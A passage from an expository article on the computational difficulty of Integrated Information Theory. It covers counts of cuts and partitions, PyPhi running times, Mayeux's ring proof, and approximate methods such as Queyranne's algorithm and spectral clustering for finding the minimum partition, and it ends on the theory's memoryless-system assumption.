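| Candidate sets | 15 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
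| Splits into two parts | 7 | 15 | 511 | 524,287 |
| Divisions into any number of parts | 15 | 52 | 115,975 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| Different directional cuts | 150 | 1,061 | 40,124,922 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Pairings of a mechanism with a possible cause or effect purview | 450 | 1,922 | 2,093,058 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| Sets of distinctions that might form a relation | 32,767 | 2,147,483,647 | 9 × 10^307 | a number with 315,653 digits |

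### Candidate sets and cuts

A system of *n* units has 2^*n* − 1 candidate sets, because each unit is either in a set or out of it, and the empty set doesn't count. A set of *n* units can be split in two in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways, because each unit goes on one side or the other, swapping the sides gives the same split, and neither side can be empty. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each neuron is one unit, the whole set has about 4 × 10^90 two-part splits, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^65 years to check them all.

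Version 4.0 also allows divisions into three or more parts. Mathematicians call the number of ways to divide *n* things into groups a Bell number. This count includes leaving everything in one group, so the number of actual divisions is one lower. Bell numbers eventually outgrow any fixed number raised to the power *n*. For 20 units, there are about 100 million times as many divisions as two-part splits.

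Directions add more. With three options for each part (inputs, outputs or both), there are 3^*k* combinations for *k* parts. Many of these come to the same thing, because a connection between two parts survives only if it leaves a part that lost just its inputs and enters a part that lost just its outputs. If a combination includes both of these kinds of part, it severs a set of connections that no other combination severs. All the remaining combinations sever everything between the parts, and so count as one cut. The number of different cuts for one division into *k* parts is therefore

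$$3^k - 2^{k+1} + 2$$

which is 3 for two parts and 13 for three. Three units have three divisions into two parts and one into three, so they allow 3 × 3 + 13 = 22 cuts. Adding up the cuts of every candidate set in a ten-unit system gives about 117 million.

Version 3.0 had far fewer cuts to try than version 4.0, about a thousand for ten units, because it allowed only one-way cuts between two parts. But each cut took much more computation, because users had to rebuild the whole cause-effect structure after it, whereas in version 4.0 they only recalculate two probabilities.

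### The probability table

A quick way to find the minimum partition would not by itself make the calculation feasible, because each added on–off unit doubles the number of rows in the transition probability matrix. The matrix for a 302-unit model of the worm has about 8 × 10^90 rows.

*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) describes the free Python package that proponents use for most of their calculations. Because the units update independently, the package needs only one number per unit in each row, the probability that the unit will be on. For 20 units, this means storing about 21 million numbers instead of a trillion. If each unit takes input from only a few others, a modeller can reduce storage further by giving each unit its own small table. But the calculation still has to deal with all the states. For example, the chance level of a next state is an average over all 2^*n*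 present states.

For a physical system, researchers also have to fill in the table by experiment, one state at a time. With 40 units and one trial per millisecond, testing every state once would take about 35 years, and noisy units would need many repeated tests. Even unlimited computing power would not remove this obstacle.

### Distinctions and relations

After finding a complex, the investigator still has to unfold its cause-effect structure. Any of the 2^*n* − 1 subsets may be a mechanism, and the investigator must compare each one with 2^*n* − 1 possible purviews for its effect and as many for its cause.

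Each pairing of a mechanism with a purview has its own minimum partition. If both contain two units, a cut can leave each purview unit attached to one mechanism unit, to the other, or to neither, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 cuts. For a mechanism of ten units and a purview of ten, the definition in version 4.0 allows about 9 × 10^12 cuts, more than 200,000 times the number for the ten-unit system itself. In a densely connected system, searching the cuts of these pairings therefore takes more computation than searching the cuts of the whole system.

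Relations look worse still, since any set of distinctions might have overlapping causes or effects. Four units allow up to 15 distinctions and so 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 sets of them, counting single distinctions. With *n* units the limit is

$$2^{(2^n - 1)} - 1$$

Each extra unit roughly squares this number and then doubles it.

Fortunately nobody has to list the relations to find Φ. Albantakis and colleagues derive a formula for the sum of their integrated information. Take one unit in one state and collect the distinctions whose cause or effect includes it. For each of them, divide φ_d by the number of units in its cause and effect, and put the results in order from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*_N. The contribution of that unit to the total is

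$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j\,(2^{N-j} - 1)$$

The formula works because a relation is only as strong as its weakest distinction. Suppose three distinctions share a unit and have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They form four sets of two or more. The weakest member is 0.1 in three of these sets and 0.2 in the other, so the total is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the formula gives the same result without going through the sets. For ten units it replaces up to 9 × 10^307 sets with about 20,000 terms at most. (Distinctions related to themselves need a separate calculation, but there is only one for each distinction.)

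This formula removes the fastest-growing step, but only for calculating the total. The investigator still needs to find every distinction before using it. Describing the experience's character, not just its quantity, still requires describing an enormous structure.

### Grainings

These counts assume a fixed choice of units, states and time step, but the theory requires the investigator to try the alternatives too. For the brain, Albantakis and colleagues mention units from brain regions through neurons to atoms and quarks, and time steps from minutes to microseconds. A neuron might have two states, "no spikes" and "any spikes" in a tenth of a second, or 256, one for each number of spikes from 0 to 255. With 256 states per unit, ten neurons have about 10^24 joint states.

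The investigator must also choose how to define a group's coarser states. For four on–off units to be treated as a single on–off unit, the investigator must decide which of their 16 joint states count as "on", and there are 32,767 ways to sort those states into two classes. Each group must also have a higher φ_s than any of its own subsets, so checking each proposed unit requires a smaller version of the whole search.

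Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to do this maximisation over all possible grainings. That seems right for the full search over space, time and states. Researchers have compared scales in small example networks, however, and PyPhi had a preliminary module for doing so. In practice, PyPhi users assume that the graining they entered is correct.

### How far the software gets

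In the PyPhi paper, Mayner and colleagues give an upper bound of O(*n*53^*n*) on the running time for IIT 3.0, so each added unit can multiply the time by more than 53. They put the practical limit for this version at about 10 to 12 units. Albantakis and colleagues give no equivalent bound for IIT 4.0.

Mayner and colleagues timed the search for the main complex in rings of noisy majority gates, using 32 processor cores. Three gates took about a second, five took 16 seconds, and seven took 2.75 hours. Going from five gates to seven multiplied the time by about 620, compared with a factor of about 3,900 under the bound. If adding two more gates multiplied the time by 620 again, nine gates would take ten weeks. Running times vary widely with the network, so the upper end of the 10-to-12 range presumably applies to networks with many missing connections, where the software can skip much of the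 work.

One of PyPhi's optional shortcuts, "cut one", tests only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. It reduced the time for seven gates to about 38 minutes. Because Φ in version 3.0 is the smallest value over all the cuts, testing fewer of them gives an upper bound on Φ.

Published calculations with version 4.0 are of a similar size. Marshall and colleagues searched every subset of an eight-unit system for complexes, and the main paper's examples of full cause-effect structures have six units or fewer. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, checked every mechanism in particular rings of up to 13 units, which is the largest exhaustive search for distinctions described here.

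### Whether the problem itself is hard

A problem can have a very large number of candidates and still be easy to solve. Twenty playing cards have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but anyone can sort them in a minute. Similarly, fast exact methods can split a network in two across the weakest total connection, although the number of possible splits is the same 2^(*n*−1) − 1. The PyPhi bound applies to one algorithm, and a much better one may exist. When Tegmark (2016) called existing methods "computationally unfeasible" in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, he was also describing the methods rather than the problem itself. No one appears to have published a proof, for either version, that rules out a fast algorithm for calculating φ_s or Φ.

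Whether the calculation counts as hard also depends on how one describes the system, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. If the input is the full probability table, it already has 2^*n* rows, and 53^*n* is about (2^*n*) raised to the power 5.7. The PyPhi algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of "efficient", although the table itself grows exponentially with *n*. Trying every cut in version 4.0 takes more than polynomial time even with the full table as input, because Bell numbers grow faster than any fixed power of 2^*n*. If the input is instead a short wiring diagram, both methods take exponential time or worse.

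There are reasons to doubt that a general shortcut exists. The fast exact searches need a measure with a mathematical property called submodularity, and *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) reports that the practical measures from later versions lack it. This does not rule out other kinds of shortcut.

For particular systems, mathematicians can sometimes avoid the search altogether. Mayeux studied a ring of *N* on–off units in which each unit turns on exactly when an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. He proved that for any *N* of at least 8 that isn't a multiple of 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. When all the units are on,

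$$\Phi \ \ge\ 2^{\lfloor N^2/8 \rfloor} \times \frac{2^{-N}}{2N} - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This guarantees a Φ of more than 26 million for 20 units and about 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. For 302 units, as many as the worm has neurons, the bound is above 10^3,338. A computer checked the proof line by line against a formal statement of version 4.0.

The proof counts affected units instead of searching the partitions. In the all-on state, the loss from a cut equals the number of units it damages, meaning those that lose at least one input they use. Mayeux worked out the best normalised score possible for a cut that damages one, two or three units, then found a cut into three arcs that scores better than all of these. The minimum partition must therefore damage at least four units, so φ_s is at least 4. A separate argument shows that every smaller set of units in the ring scores below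 4.

The result is impressive, but it covers only one very regular, deterministic ring. Under the 2025 revision of φ_s, every deterministic system scores zero, so the ring would not be a complex.

The ring also shows that cut one no longer guarantees an upper bound in version 4.0. With eight units, the best cut around a single unit damages one unit and severs seven possible connections, a ratio of about 0.14. A cut into arcs of two, three and three units can damage four units and sever 36 possible connections, a ratio of 0.11. Cut one would give a φ_s of 1, when the true value is at least 4. Because version 4.0 selects the cut with the lowest ratio, searching fewer cuts can make the result too low as well as too high.

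### Values that nobody can compute

A defender of IIT can reply that none of this counts against the theory, because a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can work out. The 10^100th digit of pi, for example, is a digit from 0 to 9 whether or not any computer ever reaches it. A brain also doesn't have to carry out the search to be conscious, since the algorithm is, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a tool for researchers.

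This is a good reply to the complaint that the calculation requires too much computing, but it assumes there is a value to find. Barrett and colleagues argue that no such value exists for brains and other real systems, because the formulas assume a system without memory. If they are right, no increase in computing power would solve the problem.

The reply also doesn't settle how anyone could test the theory. Albantakis and colleagues concede that an exhaustive calculation is infeasible for any realistic system, yet they call IIT "eminently testable". Whether that description is fair depends on which prediction is being tested.

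Some large networks don't need the full calculation. A network has a φ_s of zero if some part of it sends signals to the rest and gets none back, and a computer can check millions of units for this almost instantly. But the result is hard to test because, as Albantakis and colleagues note, a purely feed-forward system can reproduce the behaviour of any discrete system with feedback.

IIT also makes predictions about changes within one brain. According to the theory, neurons in the main complex contribute to experience even while they are silent, but stop contributing if they are made unable to fire. Proponents also expect that changing the strength of connections would alter experience even if the activity stayed the same. Researchers could look for both effects without calculating Φ, though they would need some other reason to think that the neurons belong to the complex.

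Testing the prediction that Φ is high in waking and dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia, requires a value for Φ. Researchers use proxies instead, such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures the variety in the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. William Mayner's doctoral thesis (2023) cites a mathematical result that gives some support to this approach. In the models the result covers, the variety of a system's states sets an upper limit on its average integrated information. Low variety is therefore evidence of low integration, but high variety doesn't show that integration is high, because a collection of unconnected parts can be just as varied. There is no known limit on how far a proxy can differ from Φ in a brain, so a defender of the theory could blame the proxy for a result that contradicts the prediction.

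The amount of computation required most hinders tests of what Albantakis and colleagues call a "stringent" prediction, that the set of units with the highest φ_s in the brain will be where clinical and experimental evidence suggests consciousness is located. Testing this directly would require comparing φ_s across overlapping sets of neurons. Proponents instead argue from anatomy. They expect the main complex to lie in the posterior cortex because much of it seems to be wired like the lattices that score well in six-unit examples.

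That is a long way to extrapolate, and Mayeux warns that at the sizes people can compute, designs whose Φ grows at very different rates may look almost the same. He had expected the Φ of his ring to grow doubly exponentially, as the upper limit on the number of relations does, and had written much of a proof before he found that it doesn't. Experiments that located consciousness outside the posterior cortex would refute the proponents' guess about which region has the highest φ_s, but nobody could yet say whether they had also refuted the theory.

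## Finding the minimum partition without trying them all

Several methods can find the minimum partition, or one nearly as good, while checking only a small fraction of the possible cuts. Most of them apply to measures simpler than the φ_s or Φ of version 4.0. These simpler measures use recordings of a system's activity instead of the full probability table, and researchers who use them normally consider only undirected splits into two parts.

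A chain of four units is enough to show how most of the methods work. Suppose that A and B have a connection of strength 3, B and C one of strength 1, and C and D one of strength 3, and that the loss from a split is the total strength of the connections it severs. (Actual measures of integrated information depend on the split in more complicated ways.) There are seven splits:

| Split | Loss |
|---|---|
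| A from B, C, D | 3 |
| B from A, C, D | 4 |
| C from A, B, D | 4 |
| D from A, B, C | 3 |
| A, B from C, D | 1 |
| A, C from B, D | 7 |
| A, D from B, C | 6 |

The minimum partition separates A and B from C and D.

### Tegmark's catalogue and his threshold method

In 2016 the physicist Max Tegmark catalogued the ways of measuring how much a split matters. He combined five ways of modelling the system with its parts separated, twelve choices of which states to compare and what to treat as known, and seven ways of measuring the distance between two probability distributions. Most of the 420 combinations turned out to be undefined, always zero or the same as another one. Tegmark wanted a measure that is never negative, gives zero to a system made of separate parts, and does not give zero to every deterministic system. About half a dozen stood out. The measure from version 3.0 was among them,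 but he rated it the least practical to compute. (The 2025 revision of φ_s by Mayner and colleagues does give zero to every deterministic system, which Tegmark listed as a major drawback.)

The choice of measure affects how long it takes to evaluate a single split. With on–off units, the calculation covers all 2^*n* states. If the variables are continuous and jointly normal, Tegmark's formulas need only their covariances, and the time for one split grows with the cube of the number of variables. The number of splits still grows exponentially.

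Tegmark starts from a table of how strongly each variable influences every other one a step later. He sets every influence below a threshold to zero and raises the threshold until the largest group of still-linked variables contains about half of the system. The split separates that group from the rest of the system. In the four-unit chain, any threshold between 1 and 3 removes the link between B and C and leaves the two pairs. A computer can find the linked groups quickly, in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of variables.

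Tegmark tried this on 7,000 random systems of 16 variables. He measured the information that the two halves share over two time steps, minus what they already shared at the first, and compared each result with the best of all the even splits. When the worst even split lost more than twice as much information as the best, the method found the best one 95 per cent of the time. When it lost more than three times as much, the method succeeded 99.96 per cent of the time. When no split stood out, the method overestimated integrated information, with a median error of up to 15 per cent. It can't underestimate it, because no split scores below the minimum. The method is therefore less reliable for well-integrated systems, which interest IIT's proponents most, than for systems where one split clearly loses the least information.

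### Submodularity and Queyranne's algorithm

Some measures have a mathematical property that allows an exact search without trying every split. A function *f* that assigns a number to every set of units is submodular if adding a unit to a larger set never raises the value by more than adding it to a smaller one:

$$f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S)\ \ge\ f(T \cup \{u\}) - f(T)$$

for every set *S*, every set *T* that contains *S*, and every unit *u* outside *T*. In the chain, let *f*(*S*) be the loss from separating *S* from the other units. Adding B to the empty set raises the loss from 0 to 4. Adding B to A lowers it from 3 to 1, because the strong connection between them no longer crosses the split. Adding B to A and C together lowers it from 7 to 3. The changes are +4, −2 and −4, so each is smaller than the one before, as the definition requires.

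An algorithm by Maurice Queyranne finds the minimum of any submodular function that has the same value for a set and for everything outside it, as the loss from a two-part split does. It works like this:

1. Start with any unit and add the others one at a time. If *W* is the group so far, the next unit is the one with the lowest value of *f*(*W* ∪ {*u*}) − *f*({*u*}), which is roughly the unit most strongly tied to the group.
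2. Record the loss from cutting off the last unit by itself. Queyranne proved that no split that separates the last two units has a smaller loss.
3. Merge the last two units, treat them as one from now on, and go back to the first step.
4. When only one merged unit is left, the lowest recorded loss is the minimum.

In the chain, starting from A gives the order A, B, C, D. Cutting off D loses 3, and the algorithm records this loss before merging C and D. The next round adds B to A and leaves the merged pair until last. Cutting off the pair loses 1. The algorithm then merges B with C and D, and cutting A off from them loses 3. The lowest of the three recorded losses is 1, which is the correct minimum. For *n* units, the number of times the algorithm evaluates *f* grows with *n*³.

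Mutual information, which resembles the measure in the first version of IIT, is submodular, and Hidaka and Oizumi had already applied Queyranne's algorithm to it. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Jun Kitazono, Ryota Kanai and Masafumi Oizumi tested whether the algorithm also works for two later measures that aren't submodular. Stochastic interaction measures how much predicting each part only from its own past increases uncertainty about the present. Geometric integrated information counts only the influences that pass between parts over time. For any split, geometric integrated information is at most the stochastic interaction, which is at most the mutual information. The researchers therefore expected the algorithm to work better with stochastic interaction, since it is closer to mutual information.

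The first speed tests used random networks of 3 to 60 units. With stochastic interaction as the measure, the running time grew roughly as the cube of the number of units. The fitted curves give about 197 seconds for 100 units, compared with 1.16 × 10^25 seconds for trying every split. The geometric measure takes longer because each evaluation requires its own optimisation. Its running time grew as about the 4.8th power of the number of units, which gives a little over two days for 100 units.

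Kitazono and colleagues tested the algorithm's accuracy against a full search on simulated networks of 14 units. They used two noise levels and two designs, one with random connections throughout and one made of two separate halves, with 100 networks for each combination. With stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the minimum partition every time. With the geometric measure, it succeeded every time on the fully random networks and 97 per cent of the time on the networks made of halves. When it failed, it chose the second- or third-best split, which isolated a single unit instead of dividing the network in half. The resulting value was still nearly right, so these errors are tolerable when only the amount of integrated information is needed, but not when the aim is to find where the system divides.

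### Random sampling

A 50-unit network has too many splits to try them all, so Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm with a very different method, replica exchange Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method runs several random walks through the possible splits in parallel. Each walk favours splits with low integrated information, some more strictly than others, and the walks regularly swap positions so that none stays stuck at a split that is only better than its neighbours.

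The two methods chose the same split in every trial: 20 networks for each design and noise level, and 15 one-minute recordings from electrodes on the surface of a monkey's brain. They differed in how many splits they had to evaluate:

| System and measure | Possible two-part splits | Queyranne's algorithm | Random sampling, until it stopped | Random sampling, until it first reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
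| 20 simulated units, geometric | 524,287 | 2,679 | 122,000–146,000 | 245–894 |
| 50 simulated units, stochastic interaction | 5.6 × 10^14 | 41,699 | 274,000–340,000 | 4,500–9,100 |
| 64 monkey channels, stochastic interaction | 9.2 × 10^18 | 87,423 | 608,000 | 15,900 |

The figures for random sampling are averages, and the ranges cover the different network designs and noise levels. Random sampling reached its answer sooner than Queyranne's algorithm but took much longer to stop, because it has no test for whether it has reached that answer. With a good stopping rule, it might be the better choice for systems of well over 100 units, where even *n*³ evaluations are too many.

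The agreement is good evidence that both methods found the true minimum, but it is proof only for the geometric measure on networks made of two separate halves, where the true minimum is known to be zero. In monkey recordings, Queyranne's algorithm found the true minimum for both measures in all 100 random sets of 14 electrodes, which were small enough to check with a full search. Kitazono and colleagues still advise repeating these checks on small subsets of any new data first, because the result isn't guaranteed for measures that aren't submodular.

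The algorithm extends to splits into *k* parts, but the number of evaluations grows as *n* to the power 3(*k* − 1), or *n*⁶ for three parts. It also finds the minimum partition only for a given set of units. Finding the complex requires comparing that set with every set that overlaps it as well, and Kitazono and colleagues could not express that search as a submodular problem.

### Normalisation and the correlation matrix

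Normalising the losses before comparing them, as φ_s requires, can destroy submodularity. In the chain, adding C to B raises the loss from 4 to 6, and adding C to A and B together raises it from 1 to 3. Both increases are 2, which the definition allows. φ_s divides each loss by the number of possible connections across the split, which is the number of units on one side times the number on the other. Adding C to B then raises the normalised loss from 4/3 to 3/2, an increase of about 0.17, while adding C to A and B raises it from 1/4 to 1, an increase of 0.75. Submodularity fails because C adds more to the larger set. Version 2.0 instead divided by the entropy of whichever part had less, and Kitazono and colleagues point out that with this rule even mutual information stops being submodular.

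For normalised measures, Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, used spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a network into groups that have weak links between them and are not too unequal in size. The usual form gives each unit a number, with similar numbers for strongly connected units, then separates the units with positive numbers from those with negative numbers. The numbers come from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the connection strengths. In the chain, A, B, C and D get numbers in the proportions 4, 3, −3 and −4, so the split falls between B and C.

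Toker and Sommer use the correlations between recorded signals as the connection strengths. They discard correlations below a threshold, run the clustering, and repeat this for a range of thresholds. They then calculate geometric integrated information, normalised as in version 2.0, for each resulting split and keep the split with the lowest value. This slow calculation runs only once per threshold, so a large network takes minutes.

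They compared spectral clustering and Queyranne's algorithm with a full search on simulated networks of 14 and 16 oscillating units, and on sets of 14 electrodes from two macaques called Chibi and George. The table shows how often each method found the true minimum of the normalised measure:

| Data | Spectral clustering | Queyranne's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
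| Chibi | 46 of 112 | 18 of 112 |
| George | 67 of 112 | 22 of 112 |

Queyranne's algorithm had done almost perfectly when minimising losses without normalisation. With normalisation, it isolated a single unit in 49 of the 100 simulated networks, although that was the right answer in only one of them. Spectral clustering did much better, but its success rate on real recordings was roughly half its rate in the simulations. When it missed the minimum, it missed by little. Its splits scored an average of 0.0001 normalised bits above the minimum for Chibi and 0.0002 for George, across all 112 sets of electrodes, including exact matches.

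Toker and Sommer cut each network of 50 to 300 units in half before simulating it, so they knew the correct split. The split that spectral clustering chose scored within 0.001 bits of the correct one on average, again on the normalised scale, but it was often a different split. Toker and Sommer measured similarity with the Rand index, the share of all pairs of units that both splits put together or both put apart. The index was above 0.8 for 37 of the 40 networks of 50 units but for only 10 of the 40 networks of 300 units. They suggest that large networks can have several splits across which almost no information passes. A network with no connections between its halves is also an easier case than a brain, so these tests give little evidence of how well the method works when the weakest link is only slightly weaker than the others.

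With all 125 usable electrodes from each monkey, spectral clustering separated sensory areas at the back of the cortex from association areas towards the front. Toker and Sommer then ran random sampling for ten days, which produced six alternative splits for each animal without settling on an answer. In George, the spectral split scored lower than all six. In Chibi, two of the six scored 0.0002 bits lower than the spectral split, and they resembled neither it nor each other. The amount of integrated information therefore seems fairly reliable for both animals, but the location of the weakest link is uncertain, at least in Chibi.

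### Modules, and cutting off every unit

Another option is to choose a partition by some other criterion instead of searching for the minimum. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, had earlier proposed dividing a network into its modules, which are groups of units with dense connections inside and sparse ones between. A standard score for such a division is modularity, the share of connection strength that lies within groups minus the share expected by chance. In the chain, the two pairs contain 6/7 of the total strength and chance would give 1/2, so the modularity is about 0.36. The Louvain algorithm, which they used, raises this score by moving single units between groups, then treats each group as a unit and repeats. Its running time grows only a little faster than the number of units.

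The other candidate in the study was the atomic partition, which treats every unit as a separate part and so needs no search. Toker and Sommer tested both partitions and the minimum two-part split on 15 random networks of 12 units. They cut each network in half in all 462 possible ways and checked whether each cut significantly reduced the measured integration.

The best partition depended on the measure. When the measure was based on linear regression, modules and the atomic partition detected the cuts more often than the minimum split did, even though a test with halved networks should favour a two-part split. When it was based on decoding the past from the present, modules did worst. Across the 15 networks, the atomic partition correlated strongly with the minimum split on the decoding measure (0.91) but hardly at all on the regression measure (0.10). Modules and the atomic partition both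 took less than five seconds to compute, even on the largest networks in the study.

This test is weak for IIT's purposes because a measure can fall whenever someone cuts a network and still be far too high. The atomic partition does overestimate integration. Without normalisation, as Kitazono and colleagues note, the loss grows as a system is divided into more parts, so the minimum is always a two-part split. For stochastic interaction, this is because a model in which no unit influences any other is also one in which neither half influences the other, so it can't describe the system better than the best model that meets only the second condition. In the four-unit chain, the atomic partition loses 7 and the minimum partition loses 1. With the two copying pairs in separate rooms, the atomic partition loses 4 bits, although φ_s for the four units together is zero.

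Module-based partitions are less extreme, but they also have no fixed relation to the minimum. In the 2019 study, Toker and Sommer tried the Louvain algorithm again, this time to find the minimum two-part split, and early results were much worse than with spectral clustering.

### Very large uniform networks

If all the units in a network are alike, there is hardly anything to search. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, used this to calculate integrated information for networks of infinite size. They borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each unit is either up (+1) or down (−1), and the more units are up at one step, the more likely each unit is to be up at the next. A single number *J* sets how strongly the units influence one another. In an infinite network of this kind, the average state *m* follows an exact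 rule:

$$m(t) = \tanh\big(J\, m(t-1)\big)$$

Uniformity reduces the state of the whole network to one number, the average. It also makes the minimum partition easy to find, because when every connection has the same strength, isolating a single unit severs the fewest connections and so does the least damage. It also replaces the earth mover's distance between two enormous probability distributions with a difference between averages.

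Isolating one unit out of *N* deprives the others of 1/*N* of their input, which has the same effect as lowering *J* to *J*(1 − 1/*N*). The change in each unit's average shrinks as the network grows, but there are more units to add up, and the total settles at a finite value. Over a long time span it comes to

$$\varphi = \frac{J}{2}\left|\frac{dm}{dJ}\right|$$

Integrated information then measures how sensitive the network's activity is to a slight weakening of its connections. It grows without bound as *J* falls towards 1, the critical point where the network loses its preferred direction. Aguilera and Di Paolo's approximation for values of *J* just above 1 gives a φ of about 4 when *J* is 1.01 and about 43 when it is 1.0001.

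They also modelled two regions, an "agent" with connections to itself and an "environment" with no connections to itself. Near the critical point, the agent alone had a higher φ than the combined system when the links between the two regions were weak, but a lower φ when the links were strong. Such comparisons determine where a complex ends, and this one was made for systems of unlimited size.

For finite networks, Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, tracked only how many units are up in each region, not which ones. Calculating how the probabilities change over time in a network of *N* units normally takes computation proportional to 2^(2*N*), but for a single uniform region this method reduces it to (*N* + 1)². With 100 units, that is a reduction from about 10^60 to about 10,000.

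Both studies simplify and alter the φ of version 3.0. Aguilera and Di Paolo consider only effects and follow them over many time steps instead of one. They also let units outside the chosen set behave normally, because replacing those units with noise produced infinite values of φ away from the critical point. Aguilera further restricts each mechanism to a purview made of the same units. His shortcut to the minimum partition holds for large networks whose connections are all positive, and with several regions he must also check cuts between whole regions. Under version 4.0, the one-unit cut would not automatically be the minimum, because that version compares losses per possible connection. Brains are also far from uniform. The method is most useful for studying how a measure behaves as systems grow, which six-unit examples cannot show.

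### Version 4.0

A general shortcut for φ_s would have to handle directions, any number of parts and normalisation at once. Recent studies still evaluate every cut. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes doing so for networks of four and five units, and *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) states that the search grows as O(*n*!), meaning no faster than the number of ways to order *n* units. The revision by Mayner and colleagues still requires the minimum partition, so it doesn't shorten the search, but it does provide a quick upper limit. Under the revised rule, φ_s can't exceed the intrinsic information, which requires no cuts to calculate.

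For some families of networks, a proof can replace the search. Tanabe studied noisy rings in which each unit copies its neighbour. When all the units are in the same state, each ring connection that a cut severs adds the same amount to the cut's effect, so finding the minimum partition only requires counting connections. The minimum partition is the cut with the lowest ratio of severed ring connections to severed possible connections. Tanabe solved this for rings of any size, and an exhaustive computer search for rings of two to eight units gave the same result.

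For Mayeux's ring, the loss from a partition can also be found by counting the units that lose an input. Each such unit becomes equally likely to be on or off, which halves the probability of the expected next state, a loss of exactly one bit. The cause side gives the same count only if every state has exactly one possible predecessor, so the theorem excludes rings whose size is a multiple of 3.

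One step in Mayeux's proof applies to any system. A cut of *n* units can sever at most *n*(*n* − 1) possible connections, and no cut has a lower ratio of loss to possible connections than the minimum partition. Any single cut θ therefore sets an upper limit:

$$\varphi_s\ \le\ n(n-1) \times \frac{\varphi_s(\theta)}{K(\theta)}$$

For the ring of eight units, the cut that damages four units and severs 36 possible connections gives an upper limit of 56 × 4/36, or about 6.2, and the true value is at least 4. If θ is the atomic partition, *K*(θ) is *n*(*n* − 1), so the limit equals the loss. In version 4.0, the loss from the atomic partition may therefore be greater than φ_s but can never be less.

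Mayeux uses the limit to rule out smaller sets of units as rivals to the whole ring. Any smaller set of *s* units leaves a gap in the ring. Because a unit is missing, cutting the inputs to the half of the set just before the gap damages only one of the other units. The limit is then 4*s*/(*s* + 1), which is always below 4. A ring of 20 units contains more than a million smaller sets, but one well-chosen cut per set is enough to show that they all score less than the whole ring.

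A set of units is a complex only if its φ_s is higher than that of rival sets, so upper limits alone can't show that it is one. A lower limit is much harder to get, since a single untried cut with a smaller ratio could reduce φ_s.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi have proved a general upper limit on Φ that requires no search. According to Mayeux, it grows in proportion to *n*² × 2^(2^*n*), which has more than 300,000 digits for 20 units. The ring of 20 units has a Φ of at least about 27 million, so the two limits barely narrow the possible values for a system of that size.

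## Where the theory assumes a system without memory

A partition cuts the influences in a transition probability matrix, so an investigator needs that table before looking for the minimum partition by any method. The table describes a system fully only if the system is Markovian, or memoryless. Writing *x*ₜ for the state at step *t*, this means that for every possible history

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

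Proponents state the assumption openly. Mayner and colleagues describe the starting point of the analysis in PyPhi as "a discrete Markovian dynamical system". Krohn and Ostwald showed that the whole calculation of version 3.0 follows from one joint distribution over two neighbouring time steps. If *x*₀ is the earlier state, *x*₁ the later one and *N* the number of possible states, that distribution is

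$$P(x_0, x_1) = P(x_1 \mid x_0) \times \frac{1}{N}$$

The first factor comes from the table, and the second is the uniform prior. Version 4.0 uses the same two. But the uniform prior can't supply information missing from the table, because it sets only the probability of each present state and doesn't specify what came before it.

### A different assumption: conditional independence

The calculation also assumes conditional independence (the product rule), meaning that units update independently of one another given the present state. Aguilera lists this assumption separately from the Markov property, and a system can satisfy either one without the other.

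Suppose a single coin toss at each step turns units A and B both on or both off. The pair is memoryless, because no earlier state affects the toss. "Both on" has a probability of 1/2, but the product rule gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now suppose A and B each repeat their own state from two steps ago. Given the full history, each unit's next state is certain and the product rule holds, but the present state isn't enough to predict the next one.

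Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, call the first kind of failure "instantaneous causation" and argue that a complete causal model has none. The coin example fits this well. If the coin is a third unit, and A and B copy it one step later, the present state of all three units settles what A and B do next, and the product rule works again. (They allow that quantum systems may be an exception.)

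### The unit that repeats its state from two steps ago

One unit is enough to show what goes wrong when a system has memory. Suppose the unit follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_{t-1}$$

and is on now. The probability that it will be on next is the probability that it was on one step ago:

$$P(x_{t+1} = \text{on} \mid x_t = \text{on}) = P(x_{t-1} = \text{on} \mid x_t = \text{on})$$

The rule says nothing about the right-hand side. It is compatible with a unit that has always been on, for which the answer is 1, and with a unit that has been alternating, for which the answer is 0. The table entry has no value until someone supplies a distribution over the past, and different distributions give different tables:

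| State one step ago | Probability of "on" next, if on now | Probability of "on" next, if off now | Effect information if on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 1 | 0 | 1 ibit |
| Opposite of now | 0 | 1 | 1 ibit |
| A coin toss, whatever the state now | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| On, whatever the state now | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows the unit seems to copy or invert its present state. In the last two, its present state makes no difference to the next one. Because the φ_s of a single unit in version 4.0 is its intrinsic information, the unit by itself has a φ_s of 1 on the first two tables and 0 on the others. (The 2025 revision gives zero in all four cases, but a little noise in the unit restores the difference.)

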